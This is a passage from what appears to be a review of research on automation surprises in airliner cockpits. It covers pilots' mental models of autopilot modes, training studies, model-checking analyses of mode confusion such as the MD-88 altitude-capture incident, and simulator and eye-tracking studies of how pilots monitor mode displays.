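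Go-arounds are rare, and both conditions are true in most of them, so pilots seldom have reason to doubt the simple version. When one condition is false, the aircraft climbs past its target altitude, and a pilot who is sure that it will level off may not be checking. A steady red light shows the trim problem, but the light is at the edge of the pilot's vision when most attention is on the main attitude display. Javaux recommends that designers make a condition especially conspicuous when it is usually true but has just become false.

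He therefore predicts errors by first listing the true rules and estimating how often pilots meet each rule and each condition. He then weakens the rare rules, removes the conditions that are nearly always true, and extends common patterns to the exceptions. This gives him the rules he expects pilots to carry in their heads. He expects errors in situations where the differences between these rules and the true ones matter.

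Javaux reports that his account explained "most if not all" of the difficulties that instructors or earlier researchers had described. In several cases it also predicted difficulties that nobody had yet reported, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed them. These predictions are better evidence than the explanations, since it is easier to account for an error that is already known. But he does not say how many predictions failed. His frequencies came from interviews with instructors, some of whom seldom flew on normal routes, and instructors also judged whether the predictions were right. Javaux called the results preliminary and planned to test them with questionnaires and simulator experiments.

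The account fits Mauro and colleagues' puzzling finding that experience did not improve pilots' explanations. If Javaux is right, extra hours mostly bring more practice with rules that pilots already know. Pilots can learn the common surprises, or avoid the features that cause them, without understanding the rare ones. So the survey's finding that pilots with more hours on the 737 reported fewer surprises doesn't necessarily contradict this account.

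### Would better training solve the problem?

To see how well training taught pilots the automation's rules, Sarter and Woods observed 10 crews during 15 simulator sessions as they converted to the 737-300. The pilots learned the basics quickly, and difficulties with data entry and finding information had almost disappeared after the early sessions. In later sessions, many still had trouble with indirect mode changes, the targets and logic of vertical navigation, and getting out of modes. Some used what Sarter and Woods call "recipes", sequences of steps that produced the right result without the pilot knowing why.

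A recipe stops working when the situation changes. The pilots with inert knowledge, for instance, had difficulty applying what they knew about the autothrottle to an aborted takeoff. Javaux explains that a pilot who pulls the thrust levers back above 64 knots also disconnects the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle stays engaged and pushes the levers forward again if the pilot lets go. Simulator training usually covers aborted takeoffs at high speed, because they are the most dangerous, so pilots get little practice with the low-speed exception.

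Pilots find automation hard to predict partly because they have limited time to learn it. According to Sherry and colleagues, airlines found vertical navigation so complex that they taught only its basic features, in effect leaving pilots to discover the rest and tell one another. Normal flying also gives pilots the least practice with it in the phases where its behaviour is hardest to predict. In a survey of 203 pilots at a large US airline, 73% used vertical navigation in the climb, but only 20% used it in descent and 5% on approach, mainly because instructions from air traffic control do not fit a path planned in advance. Sarter and Woods add that pilots who can work around a feature have little reason to study it, and may overestimate how well they understand it.

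The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a body set up to reduce airline accidents, examined 50 US airline incidents in detail for *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008). In all 50, the pilots could not promptly return the aircraft to its intended path. The team named two root causes: inadequate training and system knowledge, and automation that proved unexpectedly incompatible with the situation the pilots were in. Because the team selected incidents that involved mode awareness and control of the aircraft's energy, the sample cannot show how common such problems are. Crews that switched to another level of automation often made matters worse because they did not understand what the first one had been doing.

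The team wanted pilots to know their modes and targets, and to ask themselves which mode they had armed for the aircraft to fly next. But its main recommendation applies even when pilots fail to predict what the aircraft will do. If the aircraft is not doing what they want, they should switch to a more direct form of control, flying by hand if necessary, and sort out the automation later. This limits the damage once a surprise has begun.

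Mauro and colleagues looked for a link between training and understanding among 178 pilots with usable questionnaires. Where pilots had learned about automation made no detectable difference to the quality of their explanations, but those who considered the flight management system more predictable explained the events better. On the vertical navigation event, the best explanations came from pilots who considered the system both predictable and complex. Most likely, understanding the system makes it seem predictable, rather than the reverse. Training may still help, since the researchers compared sources of training, not the quality of courses. They recommend teaching what each mode controls, what it uses, what its target is and what it does next, instead of a small set of procedures.

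Sherry and colleagues built a computer tutor to do something similar. It drills pilots on the autopilot's actual logic, with extra labels that show its hidden behaviour and gradually disappear as the pilot improves. When they described the tutor, they had planned but not yet run an experiment comparing it with ordinary manuals.

NASA has tested broader training in how to monitor an aircraft. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) gave 19 airline first officers one hour of instruction between two simulator sessions. They taught the pilots to keep asking what should happen next, look for information that would confirm it, and act if something did not match. The captain in the simulator was secretly working for the researchers and made planned mistakes, such as staying in an unsuitable mode. Across 15 such challenges,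 scored from 1 to 4, the pilots' average rose from 2.80 before the training to 3.23 after. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. Pilots who handled a challenge successfully were no faster at it after the training.

The gain was statistically significant, but the study had no control group, so practice in the first session alone may explain it. The pilots also flew the second session almost immediately after the first, with the same captain, whom they may have learned to watch. The improvement might not last, or carry over to a colleague who had given them no reason for suspicion.

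In a later study by the same group, *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) gave 38 pilots an online tutorial and tested them again after two days. Scores on a multiple-choice test rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, and all but one pilot improved. Some of the earlier doubts remain, because there was again no control group and the researchers do not yet know whether the gain carries over to a simulator. The preprint *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* reports that, in a related approach, training alone did not produce the behaviours its designers wanted and sometimes produced the opposite.

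Training can teach pilots the rules and encourage them to think ahead, but it cannot supply a current value that the cockpit does not show. In another of Mauro and colleagues' events, a pilot taking off towards a hill engages the autopilot and selects a heading to turn away, but the aircraft continues straight ahead because the autopilot will not turn it below a certain altitude. Fewer than half of the pilots consistently gave acceptable explanations, so training could help. But in most aircraft the crew cannot change that altitude, and no display shows it.

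## Can a surprise be predicted from the design of the system?

Manufacturers look for automation surprises by having test pilots fly a simulation or prototype of a new design. The pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of button presses, mode changes and flight conditions. The computer scientist John Rushby wanted a computer to try them all. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) represents the automation's rules and a pilot's likely mental model in the same form. A program then searches for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

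### Two sets of rules side by side

Each description is a finite state machine, which consists of a list of states, a list of events, and rules for which state follows when an event occurs. For example, a lamp with a push button has two states, on and off, and one event, a press, which switches the lamp from one state to the other.

Let *q* be the current state of the machine and *p* the current state of the operator's mental model. Let *e* be an event, such as a button press or the aircraft reaching an altitude. When *e* occurs, the machine moves from *q* to a new state *q′*, and the mental model moves from *p* to *p′*. The analyst has to specify which pairs of *q* and *p* match. A mental model usually has fewer states than the machine, so one *p* may stand for several *q*s.

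The program starts with a matching pair and applies every possible event to it. It does the same to each resulting pair until no new pairs turn up. Both lists of states are finite, so the search must end. If the program reaches a pair that does not match, it prints the sequence of events that led there, which is a potential automation surprise. Computer scientists call this kind of search model checking. Engineers who design computer chips and communication protocols use it routinely. According to Rushby, in their experience a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more faults than partial testing of the real system.

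The program needs a mental model as input, and nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly. Rushby, Crow and Palmer argue in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (1999) that one pilot's beliefs would be too specific anyway, since the aim is to find out whether a design is prone to confusion. They prefer a generic model, which an analyst can take from training material or from a simple requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle".

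### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Their worked example comes from a NASA study by Everett Palmer, the third author. In the study, 22 crews flew two-hour trips in simulators of two airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88, and Palmer reported five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. This one involves four of the autopilot's pitch modes:

- Vertical speed mode climbs at a rate the pilot selects.
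- Indicated airspeed mode (IAS) climbs at whatever rate will hold a selected airspeed.
- Altitude capture mode (ALT CAP) levels the aircraft off smoothly as it nears its target altitude.
- Altitude hold mode keeps the aircraft at its present altitude.

The first two have no upper limit of their own. The aircraft levels off only if altitude capture is armed, which happens when the pilot sets a target altitude. Near the target, the autopilot automatically enters ALT CAP and disarms the capture at the same moment.

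The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to 5,000. The captain set that as the target altitude and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP, and a tenth of a second after that he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, with the capture no longer armed. As the aircraft climbed through its target, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

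Rushby and colleagues reduce the autopilot to four states: Hold, No capture, Armed and Capturing. The model they suggest for the pilot has only three: Hold, No capture and Capture active. A pilot with this model believes that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and that the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that the capture, once armed, stays in force until the aircraft reaches its target or the pilot cancels it. The pilot may know that ALT CAP exists, but regards it as the autopilot's way of carrying out the capture.

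These are the rules of the two machines, slightly simplified:

| Event | What the autopilot does | What changes in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed or IAS | Hold → No capture; Capturing → No capture; otherwise no change | Hold → No capture; otherwise no change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | No capture → Armed, or Armed → No capture | No capture → Capture active, or the reverse |
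| Aircraft comes near the target | Armed → Capturing | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the target | Armed or Capturing → Hold | Capture active → Hold |
| Pilot presses altitude hold | Any state → Hold | Any state → Hold |

Capture active in the pilot's model matches both Armed and Capturing in the autopilot. The other states match the ones with the same names. The rules differ in the first row, because selecting vertical speed while the autopilot is in Capturing cancels the capture, and the pilot's model has no such rule. In the simulator, the events led to a mismatch as follows:

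| Event | Altitude | Autopilot (*q*) | Pilot's model (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft is level after the missed approach | 2,100 feet | Hold | Hold |
| Captain sets the target and selects vertical speed | 2,100 feet | Armed | Capture active |
| Captain presses IAS | About 4,000 feet | Armed | Capture active |
| Aircraft comes near the target | 3 seconds later | Capturing | Capture active |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | 0.1 seconds later | No capture | Capture active |
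| Aircraft climbs through the target | 5,000 feet | No capture | Hold |

The mismatch begins when the captain turns the wheel, and he discovers it at 5,000 feet. Rushby wrote the same rules for Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a search program from Stanford University. The program found that just three events produce the mismatch. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft comes near the target, and the pilot selects vertical speed. The search took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

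### Repairs that bring new surprises

Two years earlier, Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had analysed the same incident by hand. They wrote a model of the software's behaviour and searched it for features that contribute to operators' mistakes, such as indirect mode changes. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is holding its target altitude, so that the software would match the pilot's simple mental model. A pilot who turned the wheel during ALT CAP would then change only the rate of climb.

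Rushby made the change in his own version of the rules, which also keeps track of whether the capture is armed during altitude hold. He ran the search again and found a new disagreement. If a pilot pressed altitude hold on the way up, the repaired autopilot would cancel the capture, so the climb would have no limit when the pilot resumed it. Rushby therefore let altitude hold suspend the capture instead of cancelling it.

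The next search found another problem. A pilot could press the capture button again to cancel the capture, but if the autopilot was already in ALT CAP, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. After this change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might interfere with other goals of the design, but did not report the problem with altitude hold. This is good evidence that an automatic search can add something to careful reading, even for a system this small. It is not evidence about the MD-88, because Rushby wrote the rules to illustrate the method and did not know whether they accurately described the real autopilot.

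He also used the program to study forgetting, the cause of Degani's trouble with the cruise control. He added a "whoops" event that flips the pilot's belief about whether the capture is armed, and the program found many disagreements between the model and the autopilot. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the imaginary pilot check it before every action. With the light, the model and the autopilot agreed after everything the pilot did.

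This result depends on the pilot always looking at the light, and it covers only the moments just after the pilot acts. A pilot who forgot that the capture was off, and then did nothing, could still be surprised when the aircraft climbed through its target.

### A display with a missing altitude

A pilot who knew the autopilot's rules could have predicted the MD-88's behaviour from the flight mode annunciator. When the autopilot switched to ALT CAP, the label disappeared from the window for armed modes and a new one appeared in the pitch window. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) studied another widely used airliner, which they do not name. They worked out its autopilot's rules through extensive sessions in a flight simulator, but knowing those rules would not have been enough for a pilot to predict its behaviour.

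This autopilot stores the altitude at which it enters capture mode, the capture-start altitude. When the pilot then selects a new target during a climb, the autopilot captures it if it is above the capture-start altitude. If the new target is lower, the autopilot reverts to vertical speed mode and climbs without limit.

Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, gives the example of an aircraft that is climbing to 27,000 feet and enters capture mode at 25,000. As it passes 26,000, the pilot selects a new target. Rushby considers two mental models the pilot might have. In the "folk model", based on what usually happens, capture mode always takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. In the model from the training manual, changing the target returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode, so the aircraft levels off only if the new target is still ahead of it.

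| New target | What the aircraft does | Expected from the folk model | Expected from the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs and levels off | Climbs and levels off | Climbs and levels off |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs and levels off | Climbs and levels off | Climbs and levels off |
| 25,500 feet | Descends and levels off | Descends and levels off | Climbs without limit |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit | Descends and levels off | Climbs without limit |

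Murφ found a sequence of events that defeats each model. The last row resembles an incident that a crew reported in 1989. They were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 feet in capture mode, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude, which by then was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 26,500 feet would have taken more than six minutes.

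The crew could not have learned which rule applied by studying the rules, because no display showed the capture-start altitude. Let *d*(*q*) be everything the display shows when the machine is in state *q*. Suppose two states *q*₁ and *q*₂ have *d*(*q*₁) = *d*(*q*₂), but the same pilot action makes the aircraft level off in *q*₁ and not in *q*₂. Then even a pilot who knows every rule cannot predict the outcome from that display.

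Rushby concludes that no mental model based on the information available to the pilot can keep track of this autopilot. This is slightly too strong, because a pilot who knew about the stored altitude and was watching the altimeter when the mode label changed could remember the reading. But Rushby says that pilots do not know the stored value exists, and a design that requires them to catch it at one unannounced moment is hardly adequate. He considers the autopilot's design flawed, as did Degani and colleagues in related work.

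The same autopilot has a second ambiguity, but the pilot can resolve it. The vertical speed label does not show whether the climb has a limit, as in the hidden behaviour that Sherry and colleagues described. The pilot can find out by comparing the aircraft's altitude with the selected altitude, both of which are displayed, because a climbing aircraft will level off only if the selected altitude is above it. Degani and colleagues say that many pilots do not know they need to make this comparison, and some have been surprised when the aircraft failed to level off.

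### Display gaps, knowledge gaps and their repairs

The two ambiguities separate weak feedback from poor knowledge as causes of unpredictability. For any two machine states that will behave differently, an analyst can ask whether the display distinguishes them and whether the operator's model does. There are four combinations:

| | Display distinguishes the states | Display shows them alike |
|---|---|---|
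| Operator's model distinguishes them | The operator can predict what will happen | Display gap: show the missing information, or change the machine so that its behaviour no longer depends on it |
| Operator's model merges them | Knowledge gap: teach the difference, or change the machine so that the simpler model is correct | Both gaps: neither a better display nor better training is enough by itself |

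Degani and colleagues point out that adding information does not repair a knowledge gap. If an operator does not know that some condition affects the machine, an indicator for that condition will mean nothing to them. Mauro likewise argues that surprises due to inadequate mental models need different remedies from those due to inadequate information.

To check a display and a mental model together, Degani and colleagues follow the pair (*q*, *p*) as events occur. They sort the machine's events by what the operator can observe. Some events appear individually, both on the display and in the operator's model. Others form groups that look like a single event. For example, selecting an altitude above the capture-start altitude and selecting one below it are different events for the autopilot, but to the pilot both are just a change of altitude setting. Events of a third kind are invisible, and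 *p* stays the same when they happen. The display and model are adequate if they meet two conditions:

1. Whenever the machine moves from *q* to *q′* through an event the operator can observe, the model has a corresponding move from *p* to some *p′*. If it has none, the model is wrong.
2. An event that looks the same to the operator never leads from the same *p* to outcomes that differ in a way that matters for the task. If it does, the model is too coarse and needs more detail.

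The additional detail is useful only if the display allows the operator to apply it. The model from the training manual fails the second condition in two places. One is a change of target during capture, when the pilot would need the missing altitude. The other occurs when the pilot moves the vertical speed wheel while the aircraft is holding one altitude and a different one is already selected. The aircraft will level off at the selected altitude if the new climb or descent is towards it, but not if it is away from it. The pilot can see both settings, so the second failure is a knowledge gap.

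The analyst has to specify the task, because the task determines which outcomes matter. In this case, the pilot must be able to tell at every moment whether the aircraft will eventually capture the selected altitude, so a display that correctly showed only the current mode would not be enough.

The same reasoning can show how little a display needs to contain. Degani and colleagues imagine a machine with four states and three buttons, α, β and γ. The user may press any button that does not put the machine into state 4, which is dangerous. Button γ is always safe. In state 1, β is safe and α is not, while in states 2 and 3, α is safe and β is not. The display therefore has to distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 3, but not 2 from 3. The researchers start with a single indication for all the safe states and divide it only where the same button would be safe in one state and dangerous in another.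 Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, develop this idea into a formal procedure for generating both interfaces and user manuals.

### Later uses

Other researchers have built such checks into design tools. *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification* (Feary, 2007) describes a NASA prototyping toolset that analyses a design early, when changes are cheaper, and that people can use without being experts in human-computer interaction. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines an exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and automation over time. The search covers every sequence of events in a simplified model, while the simulation follows a few sequences in more detail.

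*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applies formal models and psychological perspectives to two fatal accidents. In both, the crew could not overcome the effects of MCAS, software designed to make the 737 MAX feel and pitch like the previous generation of 737s.

The 737 MAX analysis came after the accidents, and the main surprises in the earlier examples were also known before anyone searched for them. Palmer had watched the MD-88 crew miss their altitude, and the crew on the way to 27,000 feet had filed their report more than a decade before Rushby's analysis. These cases show that the method can find real surprises, but not how many of its other findings would surprise a pilot. To find that out, researchers would have to search a new design, publish the predicted surprises, and then observe pilots who had not been told about them.

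### What the search leaves out

A search for knowledge gaps is only as accurate as the mental model it assumes. If pilots do not hold the assumed beliefs, the program may report surprises that nobody would experience and miss ones that pilots would. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) explains that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, but modelling its operator is considerably harder. Rushby suggests starting with the training material and simplifying it in the ways Javaux described. Finding display gaps depends much less on such guesses. The missing capture-start altitude would be a problem for any pilot, even one with correct beliefs about the autopilot.

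The method also leaves out attention and the time people need to react. An outline of the MD-88 incident, *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, adds that the pilot wanted a gentler level-off and looked at the annunciator before reaching for the vertical speed wheel. The autopilot changed mode while he was reaching. Under the formal test, this counts as a knowledge gap because the display distinguished the two modes. But nobody can read a new label and stop their hand in a tenth of a second, so a pilot with a perfect model of the autopilot might have turned the wheel too.

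Knowledge of the system would have helped during the more than ten seconds the aircraft then needed to reach 5,000 feet, when the blank window showed that the capture was no longer armed. The capture had armed and the captain's own action had cancelled it, so his remark that "it didn't arm" suggests that he still did not understand what had happened.

The search also doesn't indicate how often a surprise will occur. Its results don't distinguish a sequence that pilots go through every week from one they will never encounter. Some sequences may be physically impossible. For example, Rushby's rules for the MD-88 allow the aircraft to reach its target without first coming near it, and he would add detail to the rules only if such sequences produced false alarms.

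Finally, someone has to write down the rules, and there must be few enough states to search. Rushby reduced the altitudes in the 27,000-foot example to eleven levels, which left a few hundred states. Programs of this kind can handle tens of millions, so size is often manageable for an autopilot. However, when a search finds nothing, the result applies only to the rules the analyst included. Nobody can list the rules of an AI agent, so the analyst would have no complete description of it to compare with the user's expectations.

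## What have simulator studies of pilots found?

Rushby's program can find a sequence of events that might surprise a pilot, but researchers have to watch pilots to learn how many it would surprise. Surveys cannot supply that number because pilots report only the surprises they remember. This leaves out pilots who spotted a wrong mode in time and forgot about it, as well as those who never noticed that anything had happened. In a simulator, researchers can put every pilot through the same planned event and count all the outcomes, including the problems that pilots caught early.

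Researchers choose planned events because they expect them to cause trouble, so the results show how well pilots cope with a situation but not how often it arises on ordinary flights.

### Scripted events on the Boeing 737

Sarter and Woods based the events in their first experiment, published in 1994, on problems they had found in their survey and training observations. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer with working instruments but no motion. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded each pilot's actions on a sheet that listed the likely responses. The researchers staged some events in the simulator, and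 for others they asked the pilots what they would do or expected to see.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. On seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots showed gaps. Most of these tasks involved a rare situation or a prediction about the automation. The results for three of them, and for another event that caught out fewer pilots, were:

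| Task | Results for the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle; 16 left this step out |
| Predict the two most important mode labels during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Get out of approach mode while following the landing beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Start a descent in approach mode | 8 did not first lower the altitude on the control panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend |

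The last row shows actual surprises in flight, which 40% of the pilots experienced. In the row above it, five pilots mistakenly expected that selecting another pitch mode, such as altitude hold, would get them out of approach mode. Javaux later attributed this belief to how seldom pilots try this on the glideslope.

Experience made a major difference on only three tasks. For example, none of the six newcomers knew what the automation does if a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. Some pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods thought that the pilots had more problems, and more severe ones, than the earlier surveys suggested. Pilots cannot report a gap in a questionnaire if they don't know about it.

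One event tested the display's feedback more than the pilots' knowledge. At about 3,000 feet on the final descent, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal. The glideslope pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking straight at the main display. The researchers did not time these delays precisely, but an airliner at that height is normally only about four minutes from landing. They concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault.

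Many of the results are answers to questions, and a question can prompt a pilot to think of something. The pilots who left out the autothrottle step might also have discovered the problem when the levers moved forward again. But a pilot in a real aborted takeoff would have far less time to think.

*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) describes a full-mission simulation on the Airbus A320, which is more highly automated than the aircraft Sarter and Woods had studied earlier. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's systems act more independently and are more closely linked. That would fit the first factor in their account of automation surprises,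 but a comparison of two aircraft types cannot show which feature is responsible.

### Where 747 pilots looked

The researchers in the 737 experiment could not tell whether a pilot who missed something had failed to look at the display or had looked without taking it in. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to find out. They published their study in 2007, but Mumaw (2000) had already described the experiment in *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave while working at Boeing, and said that the team had finished collecting data.

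Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements, and tested their mental models afterwards. Some planned events were ordinary, such as a change of runway, a new cruise altitude, or an instruction from air traffic control that took the aircraft off its programmed route. At three other moments, the researchers made the annunciator show a false mode label that did not belong in that part of the flight, while the aircraft kept flying as before.

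*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots looked at the primary flight display 31% of the time and the navigation display 25% of the time. They looked at the flight mode annunciator, which is part of the primary flight display, only 2.5% of the time. An average glance at it lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on that display.

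Sarter suggests that the glances may be short because the labels are easy to read, or because pilots prefer to judge the automation by the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. An experiment by Diez and colleagues (2001) supports the second reason. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked them what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well, but they could often say only that some mode was engaged, not which one, especially within vertical navigation. They also tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they recalled correctly. Five pilots is a very small sample, but if they had read the labels easily and thought them important, they would probably have remembered more.

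Other studies in Sarter's review give higher figures for the annunciator. In an Airbus A340 simulator, Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that it received 4.7% of the flying pilot's attention. In a NASA simulator, Dill and Young (2015) found that at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12% of the flight. Dill and Young studied ten crews flying approaches, when modes change often, and counted both pilots, so the 2.5% from the 747 study is not necessarily typical of every phase of flight or of a whole crew.

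Spending a small share of time looking at the annunciator is not necessarily a problem, since a short label takes little time to read. It matters more whether pilots look after the label has changed. Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded 418 mode changes on 12 simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. Pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never checked the remaining 40%.

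The crew as a whole probably missed fewer than 40% of the changes. The flying pilot checked 56% of them and the other pilot 65%, so the 40% appears to be the average share that each pilot missed. If they had checked independently, both would have missed only about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). However, two pilots with the same expectations are likely to miss many of the same changes.

Boeing's research produced a similar figure. Pilots missed 30% to 40% of mode changes, according to AeroSafety World, even though a green box temporarily appeared around the new label. One reason, suggested by the timing in Björklund's study, may be that some pilots look too late. If the box disappears after about ten seconds, as the FAA's guidance suggests, a pilot who looks later sees no sign that the label is new.

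### Looking, noticing and understanding

In the 747 study, changing the cruise altitude led to a surprise much like the 737 crew's missed descent at 29,000 feet. When the pilot entered the new altitude in the flight management system, vertical navigation switched to a mode labelled VNAV ALT. In this mode the aircraft holds its altitude and does not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot returns vertical navigation to VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the calculated path.

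Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it, and the remaining seven presumably did not look at it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand the cause.

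The false labels produced even fewer detections. These are the numbers of pilots in each group:

| Outcome | New cruise altitude | Each false label |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look at the label | 7 | 8 to 10 |
| Looked, but did not correct the mode or notice that the label was wrong | 9 | 9 to 12 |
| Corrected the mode or noticed that the label was wrong | 4 | None, except for 1 pilot early in the descent |

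Better scanning could therefore have helped at most seven of the 16 pilots who missed the cruise mode, because the other nine had already looked. Mumaw and Billman say that these nine may not have registered which vertical navigation mode was active, or may not have understood what it would do. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also tested pilots' mental models of this mode, and concluded that gaps in understanding contributed to the pilots' problems, along with the poor observability of the automation. Such gaps are plausible for vertical navigation, since Mauro and colleagues found that pilots explained one of its missed restrictions worse than any other event.

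The false labels are harder to interpret. To notice that one was wrong, a pilot had to read it and know which label should have been there. The aircraft was flying normally, so pilots had nothing to correct and no other sign in the cockpit that something was wrong. The false labels show how lightly pilots read the annunciator when all is going well. The VNAV ALT label is better evidence about surprises because it was correct and had real consequences.

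Planning the events made it possible to observe both results. In a survey, the four pilots who corrected the mode would have had no surprise to report. The pilots who overlooked a false label would have had nothing to report either, because the aircraft never did anything unexpected.

### What eye fixations can show

Airlines have become interested in using eye trackers to assess how well pilots monitor their instruments. Mumaw and Billman support this but warn against relying on eye movements alone. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated instruction on the radio. Pilots can also notice movement, such as a fast-changing altitude scale, from the corner of the eye.

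People can also fail to see something they are looking at because they do not expect it. Simons and Chabris (1999) asked viewers of a video to keep track of one part of the action. Almost half failed to notice an unexpected event in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Mumaw and Billman think the same thing can happen in a cockpit. They cite the crash of Spanair flight 5022, in which a visual check before takeoff did not reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position.

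Mumaw and Billman recommend finding the stage at which a pilot's performance breaks down, whether that is looking, becoming aware, understanding, projecting what will happen, or acting. A missing fixation is fairly good evidence that the pilot didn't look, but a fixation is much weaker evidence of awareness. They consider the right action the best single sign that nothing went wrong at the earlier stages, although they would still ask pilots what they understood, presumably because someone can do the right thing out of habit. They also suggest listening to what pilots say to each other and asking them to point out anything that differs from what they expected.

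Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) give expectation an even larger role in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*. In their account, skilled pilots keep a picture of the flight in mind, use it to predict what an instrument should show, and check whether it does, rather than simply reading each instrument in turn. If the value is very different, they are surprised and try to work out why. They also use the picture to decide which instruments are worth looking at. The researchers found no scanning pattern across the whole flight deck that could describe expert monitoring.

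Björklund's results complicate this account. Pilots were no more likely to check mode changes they had commanded than those the automation had made, although they presumably expected the changes they commanded. One explanation is that pilots also expect many automatic changes, such as the one that occurs when an aircraft levels off at its target altitude. Another is that a pilot who has just pressed a button feels so sure of the result that checking seems unnecessary. Pilots in the 747 study also often failed to verify their own selections.

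### How missing expectations and weak feedback reinforce each other

The change of cruise altitude shows how the two causes can combine. A pilot who types in a new altitude expects the aircraft to fly at that altitude and does not expect the descent to be affected. This expectation gives the pilot no reason to check the mode label. The label changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV ALT, and a pilot busy with the computer's keypad can easily miss a difference of three letters.

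In level cruise, the aircraft holds the same altitude in either mode, so the speed and altitude readings, which the pilot watches most, look right and don't reveal the mistake before the descent point. If the pilot glances at the annunciator, VNAV ALT seems reasonable for an aircraft holding its altitude. Only someone who knows the rule would know from it that the aircraft will stay level at the descent point.

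Either better knowledge or better feedback might have prevented the surprise. A pilot who knew that a new cruise altitude could block the descent would have had a reason to look for the label. Even without that knowledge, a pilot could have learned this from a display that showed it plainly.

According to Sarter and Woods, weak feedback also keeps pilots from correcting their mental models over time. If a mode change goes unnoticed and causes no trouble, the pilot does not learn that it happened. If it does cause trouble, the display may not show why, and the pilot may switch to a simpler mode without finding out. The pilot's mental model then stays incomplete, so the pilot has more difficulty knowing where to look next time and what a label means. Many of the situations that would expose the error are also rare. This would help explain why experience made so little difference on most of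 the 737 tasks, and why pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge.

This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly, because the researchers observed pilots with the displays and knowledge they already had. To test how feedback affects learning, they would have to follow pilots with better and worse feedback over many flights.

### Does surprise slow pilots down?

Being surprised might make it harder for a pilot to handle the situation. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of surprise from those of startle. They expected both to slow pilots down, because startle could divert attention to a possible threat and surprise could occupy the pilot with working out what had happened.

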